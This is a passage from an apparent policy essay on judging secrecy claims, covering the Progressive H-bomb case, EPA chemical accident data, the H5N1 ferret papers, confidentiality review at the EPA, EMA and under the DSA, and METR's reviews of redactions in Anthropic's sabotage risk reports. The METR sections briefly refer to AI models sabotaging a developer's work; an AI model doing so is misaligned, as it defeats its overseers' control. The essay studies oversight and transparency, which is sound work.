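He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because it takes a large industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he found ideas in the article that he could not find in public sources, and thought they might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. Only five countries had the bomb 26 years after the first American test. He recalled that French physicists in the 1930s had overlooked a basic feature of the chain reaction and nobody noticed for about a year, as an example of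 how long a missing idea can delay progress.

On that evidence, publication might have saved a country with the necessary factories some months or years, which would be serious. But when Warren weighed the two possible mistakes, he compared the worst imaginable result of publishing with the likely result of a ban. He wrote that a mistake against the magazine would infringe its rights, while a mistake against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Under the expected-harm formula, he would have had to ask how much the article raised the chance of thermonuclear war, and nothing in his findings suggests that it raised it by very much.

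Another of Warren's examples weakens his argument. He thought Morland's skill in picking out the relevant facts was part of what the article added, and mentioned the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. But the governments Warren feared would read the article had their own physicists, some of whom could presumably do what Taylor did.

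Warren's argument about what the public needed to know was stronger. He saw no plausible reason why people needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. Morland and his editor could answer that they were trying to show the information wasn't really secret, which is hard to do without printing it.

Other people's findings soon supported their argument. In May 1979, a researcher found a weapons report on the open library shelves at Los Alamos, another government weapons laboratory. The government had declassified it by mistake. In September, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much the same design. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days (*The H-Bomb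 Case*). The lawsuit may even have helped people like Hansen, because it had in effect publicly confirmed that Morland was right.

Publication was only a rough test of the prediction. India and North Korea have since announced hydrogen bomb tests, in 1998 and 2017. There is no public evidence that either country used the article, but a country that had saved a year by using it would be unlikely to say so.

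### The worst accident at every chemical plant

In 1984 a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress later required American plants that handle very dangerous chemicals to work out the effects of a worst-case accident. About 15,000 plants filed estimates of how far a toxic cloud or explosion would reach, how many people lived within that distance, and whether there were schools or parks there.

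The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) planned to put all this on the internet. The FBI and intelligence officials objected that anyone in the world could search it anonymously for a target. The EPA agreed to leave the worst-case figures off its website, but freedom-of-information law might still have forced it to release the whole database. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), by the EPA and the Department of Justice, explains that in August 1999 Congress exempted the figures from that law for at least a year. Congress also required the government to assess how much posting them online would increase the risk of terrorism and how much publicity would encourage companies to prevent accidents.

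President Clinton gave the terrorism question to the Department of Justice and the accident question to the EPA. This division made sense because each agency had a reason to investigate its own question thoroughly. But no independent adjudicator chose between their findings, and the two agencies then wrote the rule together.

The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) concluded that the database would offer terrorists "one-stop shopping" for the best targets. Nobody had yet succeeded in causing such a release in the US, but law enforcement had stopped two domestic plots in two years.

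The EPA's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure* (2000) cites about 1,900 serious accidents that the plants had reported over five years, with 33 deaths and 8,300 injuries. The EPA expected publicity to reduce such accidents because routine toxic emissions had fallen after companies had to report them publicly. Those emissions fell by 43% from 1988, while industrial production rose by 28%.

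Industry critics replied that regulation and economics explained most of the fall. The EPA accepted that several things had contributed, but pointed out that plants criticised in the press cut their emissions more than other plants did, even when their emissions were already fairly low. This is decent evidence that embarrassment reduces pollution, which happens every day and which neighbours can measure, but weaker evidence about accidents that might never happen.

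In the final version of *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), the Department of Justice and EPA admitted that they didn't have enough data to estimate how many deaths each approach would prevent or cause. They leaned towards restriction because a deliberate release would probably do more damage than an accident, and because posting the figures would create a danger at once, while making plants safer would take time. One commenter objected that accidents were actually killing people, whereas the terrorist attack was a fear of the unknown. Another asked whether the government should also hide baseball schedules and stadium capacities, since a terrorist could use those to estimate casualties. The agencies answered that a chemical plant, unlike a stadium, could itself be a weapon.

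The harder objection was that much of the information was already available. Both agencies agreed that a skilled person could estimate a plant's worst case from public data. The database made it possible to compare thousands of plants in an afternoon, without doing any calculations or speaking to anybody. But the EPA had found that ordinary people wouldn't do the calculations themselves. Withholding the database therefore kept the information from anyone unwilling to make an effort, including casual criminals and nearly all of the plants' neighbours, while a patient terrorist could still have picked one plant and worked out the figures.

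### Ten plants a month, no photocopies

The agencies compromised by letting people see the figures in supervised reading rooms. Visitors who show identification can read paper files on up to ten plants a month, anywhere in the country. They may take notes but not make copies. The government accepted that someone could type up their notes and post them, but thought this would take a lot of work and that readers would trust the notes less than an official document. The EPA also set up a service that tells people whether a given address might lie in the danger zone of at least one plant.

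This was a clever design because it removed bulk searching and anonymity, the features that worried the Department of Justice most, and still let residents look up the plants near them. Its weakness, which the EPA had already described, was that people rarely asked for paper records. The public made only about 3,500 requests a year for those on hazardous chemicals, although some 560,000 sites had to file them. Local officials could have helped by telling residents the figures, which the law allowed. But they faced criminal fines of up to $1 million for wilfully releasing the actual files, and the EPA found that this had scared many of them off handling the data at all.

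The rule is still in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000). There are 55 reading rooms, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Seeks to Renew Chemical Accident Data Reporting Rules*, a summary of a government notice. According to the notice, 385 people and agencies would spend an estimated total of 610 hours a year on the whole system. If that is roughly right, hardly anyone visits the rooms.

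Nobody ever tested either prediction. The government never posted the full database, so there is no way to know whether posting it would have led to an attack. The safety benefit was easier to check, because the EPA did put summaries from the plants online. Some plants had included all their worst-case figures in these summaries and others almost none, so the agency could have compared their accident records over the following years.

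Caution about the worst-case figures has not prevented the removal of other data about the plants. The EPA opened an online tool with some of this other data in March 2024 and had taken it down by April 2025, according to the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters' *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025). The tool never contained the worst-case figures, and the campaigners argued that Congress and the EPA had already decided the public could see its contents. In 2026 the EPA proposed a public database that had no map and could be searched only by county or plant name, according to Harvard Law School's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*.

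### Two papers about ferrets

In 1979, the Federation of American Scientists warned Judge Warren that genetic engineering might one day produce means of destruction that nobody should publish. In 2011, an official committee decided that it had produced one.

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government, which had funded the research, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. The board's members were mostly biologists and could read the unpublished papers in full, so they were far better placed than Warren to judge the danger.

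They voted unanimously to recommend that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods or the specific mutations. In a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Official Statements* (2013), they called the possible harm "of unusually high magnitude" and thought it outweighed the benefits of full publication. Their advice was not legally binding, but the journals held the papers back. The editors would consider cutting the papers only if flu researchers and health officials could get the omitted details another way.

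The US government started to look for a way to do this and didn't find one. In February 2012 the World Health Organization invited 22 people to Geneva, including scientists involved in the work and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. Under tight security, they read the full and redacted versions of both papers. They couldn't see a quick way to choose who should get the details, deliver them securely to laboratories all over the world and keep them confidential. Some also pointed out that both teams had used well-known techniques, so knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what was missing. The group concluded that redaction was not workable for these papers.

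Comparing the two versions side by side was the most direct test of a redaction in these disputes. The group was hardly neutral, since the authors' colleagues wanted the papers published. But the board's own experts could check the argument about standard techniques.

The board met again at the end of March to consider revised papers. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 that the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper should be published after some scientific corrections.

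The majority no longer thought the papers described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. One author had explained that the altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe. The majority also thought the mutations could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in the wild, and worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the US seemed to be hiding information about a disease they were living with.

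The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper gave readers enough information to misuse it in the near future. They doubted that it would help health officials soon, because existing surveillance couldn't detect a dangerous strain before it spread. The mutations that appeared in the laboratory also might not be the ones that appear in nature, in which case looking for them could distract officials.

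People also disagreed about why the board had changed its mind. Kawaoka told Scientific American (*Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*) that its members had come to better understand the public health benefits. *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, published by CIDRAP, reports that board member Michael Osterholm complained that the agenda of the March meeting was slanted, which the National Institutes of Health denied. Osterholm directed CIDRAP, a research centre. It probably also mattered that the board had no secure way to share the details with health officials alone, so its members had to choose between publishing them and withholding them from almost everyone.

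The government accepted the new advice, and both papers appeared within three months. *Science* devoted a whole issue to the subject and made it free to read, as the blog emptywheel noted. No one has since publicly linked an outbreak or an attack to either paper. That counts against the fear of misuse in the near term, but it can't show that the risk was zero, because an event with a 1% chance most likely wouldn't have happened either.

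### Telling strong hazard claims from weak ones

In November 2012 the board described the features of flu research that might justify restricting publication, in its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012):

- the research produces a strain that spreads more easily, causes worse disease or is otherwise more dangerous;
- the harm could come soon;
- vaccines, drugs or other defences are missing or inadequate;
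- a wrongdoer would need little extra information and only readily available skills and materials.

The board added that a single extreme feature might be enough, and that all the features call for judgement. These are good tests of how dangerous a finding is. But keeping even a very dangerous finding secret may achieve little, and the board's list doesn't directly address that problem. The disputes suggest four questions that do.

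| Question | A strong claim | A weak claim |
|---|---|---|
| What could a capable reader already find? | Experts given only public sources can't reconstruct the missing passage | They can, or the passage is already in print |
| How much does the detail add? | It removes the main thing stopping an attacker | Materials, money or practical skill would still stop most attackers |
| Do defenders need it? | The few people who need it already have it | Many people in many places need it to protect themselves |
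| How soon will others find it? | Decades, or long enough to prepare a defence | Months, with nobody using the delay to prepare |

The answer to the first question depends on which reader the claimant is worried about. A government trying to build a hydrogen bomb can hire physicists, so it might work out the design even if a journalist had never seen it in print. Leaving out a page is much more likely to stop an amateur. A claimant should therefore have to name the kind of attacker it fears and not switch to another. Warren's reasoning is hard to follow partly because he seems to switch attackers, starting with a mid-sized country that wants to save time and ending with a power capable of destroying everyone.

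Attackers often lack equipment or skill rather than information. Building a nuclear bomb takes factories, and using a flu paper to cause harm takes a laboratory and years of training. AI developers already test how much their models help with a task by comparing how well people do it with the model and with only the internet. They could test a redacted page in a similar way, by giving trustworthy volunteers a harmless task of similar difficulty and an equivalent page of information about it. If the volunteers did no better with the page, the case for secrecy would be weak, however frightening the subject.

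The three disputes differ most sharply in who needs the information for defence. Secrecy about the hydrogen bomb hardly hindered defenders, because the officials trying to stop its spread worked for governments that already knew the design. The people who needed the flu data worked in laboratories across the world, including in poorer countries that had supplied samples of the virus. Anyone living near a chemical plant needed the accident data. Secrecy does more harm when defenders are more scattered, because they are harder to reach privately.

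The same test can support publishing part of an AI finding and withholding the rest. If a model finds a way to make a pathogen resist a drug, doctors need to know that resistance is possible and which other drugs still work, but they don't need to know the method.

The last question is how the time gained by secrecy will be used, because a hidden fact rarely stays hidden for good. The injunction against *The Progressive* gave the government a little over six months, and it's hard to think of anything officials did in that time to make a hydrogen bomb less dangerous. Delay is much more useful when someone uses it to reduce the danger. The biosecurity board suggested withholding a finding until a defence was tested and widely available, which gives the claimant something to do and the adjudicator a way to check progress.

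A discovery made by an AI model may be especially hard to keep secret for long. Morland needed months of reading and interviews, and few people would have taken the trouble. But if one company's model can find a method when asked, a competitor's model of similar ability may soon give it to anyone who asks the same question. A developer making a hazard claim could check this by asking publicly available models the question, including those that people can download and run without safeguards.

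## Regulators that check companies' confidentiality claims

Some regulators check secrecy claims as part of their ordinary work, whereas the biosecurity board read the two flu papers because officials were alarmed, and most of the judges in earlier disputes looked at a file only because somebody had sued. Companies must send these regulators documents, mark the parts they want kept secret and give reasons, and officials accept or reject the claims. Nearly all of the claims concern trade secrets rather than hazards, but there are enough of them to show how often companies overclaim and how long the checking takes.

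### Chemicals

US companies send the EPA information about their chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). For example, a company must notify the agency before it makes a new chemical. For decades, companies could mark much of what they filed as confidential with little explanation, and the EPA seldom objected. Congress tightened the rules in 2016.

Under the current text in the U.S. Code, a company has to claim confidentiality when it hands the information over. It must state that it has kept the information confidential, that no other federal law requires its release, and that it has reasonable grounds to think two things:

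- release would probably do substantial harm to its competitive position;
- nobody could readily discover the information by reverse engineering.

A company official must certify that the statement is true. The company usually also has to support the claim with evidence about the particular information. An American agency, by contrast, doesn't have to produce a Vaughn index until a requester sues.

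The law exempts many kinds of information from substantiation, including manufacturing processes, customers, suppliers, production volumes and the exact recipe of a mixture. The EPA doesn't routinely review confidentiality claims for this information, and the claims don't expire. Most of the information would interest competitors more than people living near the factory, though residents might want to know the production volume.

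Claims that hide a chemical's identity get the most attention. The company must supply a generic name that describes the chemical's structure as closely as possible without revealing the secret part. The EPA also gives each hidden chemical a code and uses it on public documents about that chemical, so readers can tell that two toxicity studies concern the same substance without knowing what it is.

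The EPA has ninety days to rule on every claim that hides the identity of a chemical already on sale. It must also review at least a quarter of the other claims that need substantiation, and does so by taking every fourth submission. A company whose claim is denied gets written reasons and normally has thirty days to sue. If it sues, the information generally stays secret until the court rules.

Checking a sample of claims saves a lot of work, but it deters overclaiming only if a failed check brings a penalty. Under TSCA, a company whose claim fails mostly just loses the claim. A doubtful claim has a three in four chance of escaping review, and the company risks little if the EPA does review it. Tax authorities audit a much smaller share of people, but they can fine those they catch underpaying.

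Under TSCA, the EPA can't withhold a health and safety study requested under FOIA as confidential business information, except for parts that would reveal how a company makes a chemical or the proportions in a mixture. Congress decided this for the whole category, so nobody has to weigh the public interest study by study. Hattingh's proposed exception for AI safety information is similar. But an AI version would need to account for hazardous content, because chemical studies mostly report effects on test animals, while transcripts from testing a model's knowledge of weapons can contain usable instructions.

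If a treating doctor or firefighter needs to identify a chemical that a company has kept secret, the EPA must tell them what it is in an emergency. The company can ask for a signed confidentiality agreement afterwards.

### How the EPA has ruled

By 1 April 2025, the EPA had ruled on 10,693 cases involving claims of confidential business information (CBI), according to its *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*. It approved all the claims in 61% of the cases, denied all of them in 28%, and approved some and denied others in the remaining 11%.

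The EPA approved a much larger share of claims at the start. In an early batch of 667 rulings, it approved 97.8% at least in part, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a US campaign group. The agency may have become stricter, or it may have received more claims with missing paperwork. Its totals don't show which, because they don't separate companies that gave no proper reasons from companies whose reasons it rejected. EDF also complained that the EPA explained its rulings in boilerplate and that, unless a claim concerned a chemical's identity, readers couldn't tell what kind of information the agency had agreed to protect. The judges in *King* had a similar objection to the FBI's codes, though here the vague explanations came from the adjudicator.

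The backlog is harder to measure, because the EPA's table doesn't add up. It lists 25,027 cases in total, but the decided cases, those that needed no decision and those still under review come to almost 35,000. The table lists 17,364 unfinished cases, but subtracting the finished cases from the total leaves about 7,500. Even if the lower figure is right, most of those cases must have been past the deadline, because EPA figures from six months earlier imply that about 1,000 new cases arrive every ninety days. In the same six months, 1,948 new cases came in, while the number of fully approved cases rose by 150 and the number of fully denied cases by 196.

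Missing the deadline doesn't end a claim, so the information stays secret. A company with a weak claim therefore gains from a slow regulator.

### When chemical secrets expire

Most substantiated claims made since June 2016 last ten years. To extend a claim, the company must apply at least thirty days before it expires and justify the secrecy again, which it can do any number of times. The EPA must review every extension request, not just a quarter of them, according to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026). If the company doesn't apply, the protection ends and the EPA may publish the information without further warning.

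This is a good rule because it makes the company do some work to keep an old secret. Many ten-year-old secrets are probably not worth the time it takes to fill in the form. The first claims were due to expire on 22 June 2026, and the EPA published a list where companies could look for their claims, according to Mondaq's *EPA releases first list of CBI claims scheduled to expire*. Several thousand submissions will follow by the end of 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EPA prepares for TSCA CBI sunset amid industry concerns and litigation*. It is too early to tell how many companies will let their claims lapse.

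Here too, though, if the EPA is late in warning a company or reviewing its request, the information stays secret until the agency catches up. In June 2026, another law firm, Beveridge & Diamond, reported that the EPA was falling further behind on its deadlines under the Act and might face budget cuts.

Companies also resist showing the information to a few people under strict conditions. In a lawsuit brought by EDF, a judge ordered the EPA to produce about 84 complete notices about new chemicals under a protective order. The chemical maker Arkema, which had filed some of the notices, sued in March 2026 to stop the EPA from disclosing its secrets. According to Steptoe, Arkema argued that the order required the EPA to disclose too much and didn't adequately protect the company's secrets.

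### Medicines

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new drugs for the EU, has published companies' own reports of their clinical trials since October 2016, with a long interruption. EMA starts from the position that clinical data generally isn't commercially confidential, according to its *Clinical data publication*, so a company that wants to redact something has to argue for an exception.

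The company submits its reports with the proposed redactions marked and a table justifying them. EMA staff review the proposals and tell the company which they accept. According to LexBlog, the company then has seven days to agree in writing and apply the decision. In the published report, each accepted redaction appears as a black box with a red label, so readers can see where something is missing. The EU's Code of Practice for AI doesn't require companies to show readers where they have removed something.

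EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) provides the best evidence on overclaiming. It covers 54 applications and 1.3 million pages. Companies proposed 454 commercial redactions, and EMA rejected 345 (76%), some for more than one reason. The most common reason, which applied to 216, was that the company hadn't justified the claim well enough. Half of the rejected redactions covered information that was already public, and EMA concluded that companies don't routinely check for this before filing. In the end, only 134 pages contained a commercial redaction, about one in ten thousand.

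The redactions that remained after review mostly look like real secrets, such as detailed laboratory methods, plans for future products and contracts with suppliers. They hide very little that someone would need to judge whether a drug works.

The 76% figure is hard to interpret. EMA counted a passage once for each document it appeared in, so a company that repeated one weak claim across ten documents added ten to the total. The figure also covers the first year, when companies were still learning what EMA would accept. Still, 26 of the 54 applications proposed no commercial redactions, which suggests that many companies can do without them when someone will read their reasons.

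EMA's system has been slow and fragile. It aimed to publish reports within sixty days of a drug's approval but had too few staff to keep up. Fourteen of the 54 applications failed an initial check and companies had to resubmit them, mostly because of problems like file names. Nineteen of the final versions also had faults. EMA later suspended publication for everything except COVID-19 medicines. It restarted only with new medicines it assessed from September 2023, and planned to widen the scheme from April 2025.

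The EMA reviews redactions before it publishes anything, so when it is short of staff, readers get nothing. SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead have developers publish the redacted version immediately. If officials checked the redactions afterwards, a backlog would not delay the rest of the report.

### PTC Therapeutics

EMA also releases documents on request, and in 2015 it decided to release a redacted report on a clinical trial of Translarna, a drug made by PTC Therapeutics. PTC argued that the law should presume the whole report to be confidential. Advocate General Hogan, an adviser to the EU Court of Justice, took a view favorable to PTC. Bore (2020), in *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*, says that Hogan's view surprised many observers and that the Court rejected it.

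The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) explains that an agency may presume that a type of document is confidential, but can always examine the particular document instead. A company that objects to release has to explain what the data is, what it is for, and how releasing it would specifically harm the company. A general warning that competitors might misuse the data isn't enough. PTC hadn't told EMA precisely which passages worried it.

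The company must also give this explanation before the agency decides. PTC and a maker of animal medicines with a similar case had offered witness statements afterwards, but the Court held that judges should assess the agency's decision by what it knew at the time. This is stricter than the American practice in *King* and *RCFP v. FBI*, where the government got another chance after explaining itself badly. I think the European rule is better for routine claims, since it gives companies no reason to save their arguments for court. It could be dangerous for a hazard claim, where the public would bear the consequences of the company's mistake.

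Even so, the Court ruled more than four years after EMA's decision.

### Platforms

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets researchers study data held by online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Researchers first apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data safe and need it to study "systemic" risks, such as interference in elections. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. In Ireland, that regulator is Coimisiún na Meán, which makes the request to the platform on the researcher's behalf, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

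The platform then has fifteen days to ask the regulator to change the request. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, a law firm's copy of the article, lists only two permitted reasons: the platform doesn't have the data, or giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. Danger to the public is not a permitted reason, so under the same rule, an AI company that thought its data would help someone build a weapon would have to object on the grounds of confidentiality or its own security.

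A platform that objects to a data request must propose another way to give access, or other data that would suit the research. Suppose researchers ask for the scam messages that got past a platform's filter. The platform could say that a leak would teach scammers how to beat the filter, and offer to let the researchers analyse the messages on its own computers, or to hand over last year's messages, from before it changed the filter. To make either offer, the company has to work out which part of the data is dangerous. The regulator also gets an option between full access and none.

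The regulator has fifteen days to decide on the objection, and it can reject a useless proposal from the platform. The detailed rules also provide for mediation and for consulting independent experts, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

Researchers have been able to apply since late October 2025, and the early results are discouraging. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe their team's application, made the day the portal opened, for TikTok data about paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected it on 19 February 2026, about eighty working days later, for failing five of the seven criteria. The researchers couldn't prove that they worked at universities because their documents weren't in a language the regulator accepts. They blame themselves for much of this and describe the procedure as a legal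 one, with a much higher burden of proof than a grant application.

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Irish law firm Matheson wrote that year that it expected the Irish regulator to send its first request to a platform soon. The fifteen-day deadlines may be short, but they start only after months of vetting, and there is no public ruling yet on a platform's security objection.

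An AI company may be among the first to make such a claim under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reported that the EU brought ChatGPT under the act's stricter rules in August 2026. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search*, notes that ChatGPT counts as a search engine because the DSA has no category for AI. The stricter duties normally begin four months after a service is designated, so researchers may soon be able to request OpenAI's data if they can tie the request to a systemic risk in the EU.

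### Comparing the three

| | Chemicals (EPA) | Medicines (EMA) | Platforms (DSA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 25,027 cases in almost nine years | 454 proposed redactions in the first year | 49 researcher applications in almost seven months |
| Deadline | 90 days | 60 days after approval, to publish | 15 days to object, then 15 to decide |
| Speed in practice | Thousands of cases probably overdue | Missed the target, then suspended most publication | About 80 working days to reject one application |
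| Claims rejected | 28% of decided cases fully, 11% partly | 76% of proposed redactions | No rulings known |
| If the regulator is late | The information stays secret | The whole report stays unpublished | The researchers wait |

The EPA and EMA rejection rates aren't directly comparable, since one EPA case can contain many claims and EMA presumes that most of the material isn't confidential. Still, both are far above the 4% or so of national-security cases in which American judges ordered any disclosure. Much of the gap must come from the subject, because letting a rival learn a laboratory method doesn't put lives at risk. Some of it probably comes from who is judging, because a regulator's scientists know what is already in the textbooks and see enough claims to recognise a bad one.

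AI developers would give regulators much less work than chemical companies do. If ten developers each published ten reports a year, with ten redactions per report, a regulator would have 1,000 redactions to check, roughly twice EMA's load in its first year. Trade secret claims look manageable at that scale. Hazard claims would take longer to check because reviewers would have to find out what an attacker could already do.

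### When secrecy needs no harm

A regulator can reject a confidentiality claim only if the law sets a standard that a claim can fail. FOIA exempts trade secrets and "confidential" commercial information from disclosure. From the 1970s, courts generally required proof that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm, but in 2019 the standard became much easier to meet.

The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the US Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamp payments. The trial judge found that releasing the figures would do shops little competitive harm and ordered the release. The department did not appeal, but a trade group, the Food Marketing Institute, took the case to the Supreme Court. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), six justices held that "confidential" just means private, and that information qualifies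 at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Justice Breyer, writing for himself and two others, would also have required proof of genuine harm to the owner's business.

Under the majority's natural enough reading of "confidential", a company can largely qualify for secrecy by keeping its information private. The 2016 rule that agencies must foresee harm before withholding records may restore part of the old test. Lower courts have disagreed about that, because some think losing confidentiality is itself the harm. If an AI developer gave its unredacted safety reports to a federal agency that promised to keep them private, a requester would have a hard time obtaining them.

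The ruling interprets FOIA, so Congress can set a different standard in other laws. It did so in TSCA, which still requires a chemical company claiming confidentiality to have grounds to expect substantial competitive harm from disclosure. A legislature that wants someone to review AI companies' redactions could set a similar standard, but it would need to write the harm requirement into the statute.

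### When the government has to pay

The other limit is the constitutional rule from *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which xAI's property argument relies on. Monsanto had given the EPA research on its pesticides, and Congress later let the agency disclose some of it.

The answer depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each piece of data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After Congress changed the law in 1978, Monsanto knew that the EPA might disclose its data and submitted it anyway in exchange for permission to sell its pesticides. It had no claim to payment for that data, or for data submitted before 1972, when the law did not guarantee confidentiality. The Court left the law in force and told Monsanto to seek compensation, although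 Hattingh describes the Court as striking down part of the law.

Later judges have sometimes found that companies could expect secrecy even without being promised it. Hattingh describes a 2002 ruling in which the federal appeals court in Boston blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients. The court found that Philip Morris could reasonably expect secrecy because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

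This is why Hattingh wants AI laws to limit trade secrecy early. If a statute warned that a regulator may review and overrule redactions, it would be harder for a developer to claim that it expected any report written afterwards to stay secret.

*Monsanto* is a bigger obstacle to publishing secrets than to reviewing them. A secret keeps most of its value against competitors if only a regulator reads it, under a duty of confidentiality. If the regulator finds that a redacted passage was already in a textbook, the passage was not the developer's trade secret, and the state takes no property by disclosing it. If the secret is real and the public needs to know it, the state may have to pay compensation to publish it.

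## Outside reviews of what AI developers withhold

American AI developers don't have to show their redactions to an agency like the EPA. The closest thing to adjudication has been a series of reviews by the non-profit METR, which has read the full text of several risk reports by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and published its opinion of what Anthropic removed. METR's staff test AI models for a living, so they are better placed than most judges to recognise when information a company calls secret is already known throughout the field. But they review only what a company agrees to show them, and they can only give advice.

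### Four criteria

The first of these reviews concerned a pilot report from 2025, in which Anthropic argued that two of its models were very unlikely to sabotage its work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic handed over both the original and the redacted version and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR used four criteria:

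- **Scope:** what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons the company gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether any removed passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

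The third criterion is a public-interest test. The fourth, materiality, is whether readers can trust the rest of the document without the withheld passage. It has no close equivalent in information law, where an adjudicator mostly considers the effects of releasing a passage. A reviewer can say publicly whether an omission is material without revealing what was withheld.

As worded, though, the materiality test covers only redactions related to a disagreement. It would miss a secret passage that persuaded METR the company was right, which is the passage a sceptical reader would most want to see. In practice, METR applied the test more broadly and included redactions that affected its assessment of the report's claims.

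None of the four criteria requires estimating how likely harm is or what a competitor could already find out. METR accepted that the details removed from the pilot report would "plausibly benefit" Anthropic's competitors. The EU court that ruled against PTC Therapeutics would have wanted to know which details would benefit competitors and how.

### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic sent METR two versions of its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February and March 2026. METR published a review of each version and recommends the first review, because it covers the report as METR originally received it. The second, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, covers the redactions in some detail. The public report had five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason.

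Anthropic had labelled four of the five removed passages "intellectual property protection". METR thought the label fit the four as a group, but noted that one was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had removed the fifth for "public safety reasons", and METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons".

The label on a redaction determines which test the claim has to pass. California's SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets but doesn't list commercial sensitivity as a ground. In a document the law covers, Anthropic would have had to argue that the mislabelled passage was a trade secret, and because trade secret law is broad, it might well have succeeded. The "public safety" label matters more. A reader who sees only that label will probably imagine something like a recipe for a weapon, but the passage may concern a weakness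 in the company's own defences, which the company could fix before publishing the passage.

On balance, METR supported all five redactions. It thought that disclosure would have some downside for Anthropic in each case without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. However, it also thought that Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside. An American judge who reached that view of a government file would normally order the agency to release that part, but METR could only mention it. METR's test also slightly favours the company because it requires disclosure to be justified, whereas British law requires the party claiming secrecy to show that secrecy is worth more.

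The 2025 review had a more visible effect. Anthropic had removed technical details about how it filtered training data, how it trained its models and how they differed from one generation to the next, as well as the status of some internal research. It gave two general reasons for all of these removals, the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. The footnotes in the 2026 report improved on this by giving a reason for each gap.

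METR agreed with both reasons in 2025, but found that some of the missing details mattered. Part of Anthropic's case was that its newer models weren't dramatically more capable than older ones, and it had blacked out some of the evidence for that. METR recommended summarizing that evidence. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method, and added some details about how two of the models differed.

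The estimate itself stayed secret, so readers learned that someone outside the company had seen the evidence, but not how strong it was. This modest gain still shows that a reviewer without any powers can sometimes get a company to explain more, at least when the company invited the review.

### What a review of redactions misses

A company's answers to a reviewer's questions can matter as much as the redacted passages. METR asked more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report, and Anthropic answered them privately. METR said it had not considered whether each piece of that information belonged in the public report.

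Some of the answers became public through the review. Anthropic told METR that an automated check of the environments it uses to train models had failed to run on 4% of them, and that staff had checked those by hand. METR published this, along with its view that the hand check had substantially reduced its concern. In another case, METR wanted to know why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research. Anthropic explained privately, and METR withdrew its objection. Readers know that the explanation satisfied METR but not what it was, which puts them in the same position as a requester whose judge has read a sealed statement.

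A report can also contain too little evidence even if its redactions are justified. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the danger of AI automating AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, including results from METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. A reviewer who only compared the redacted and unredacted versions would have missed this problem, because the missing evidence was in neither.

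### Four companies and a silent exit

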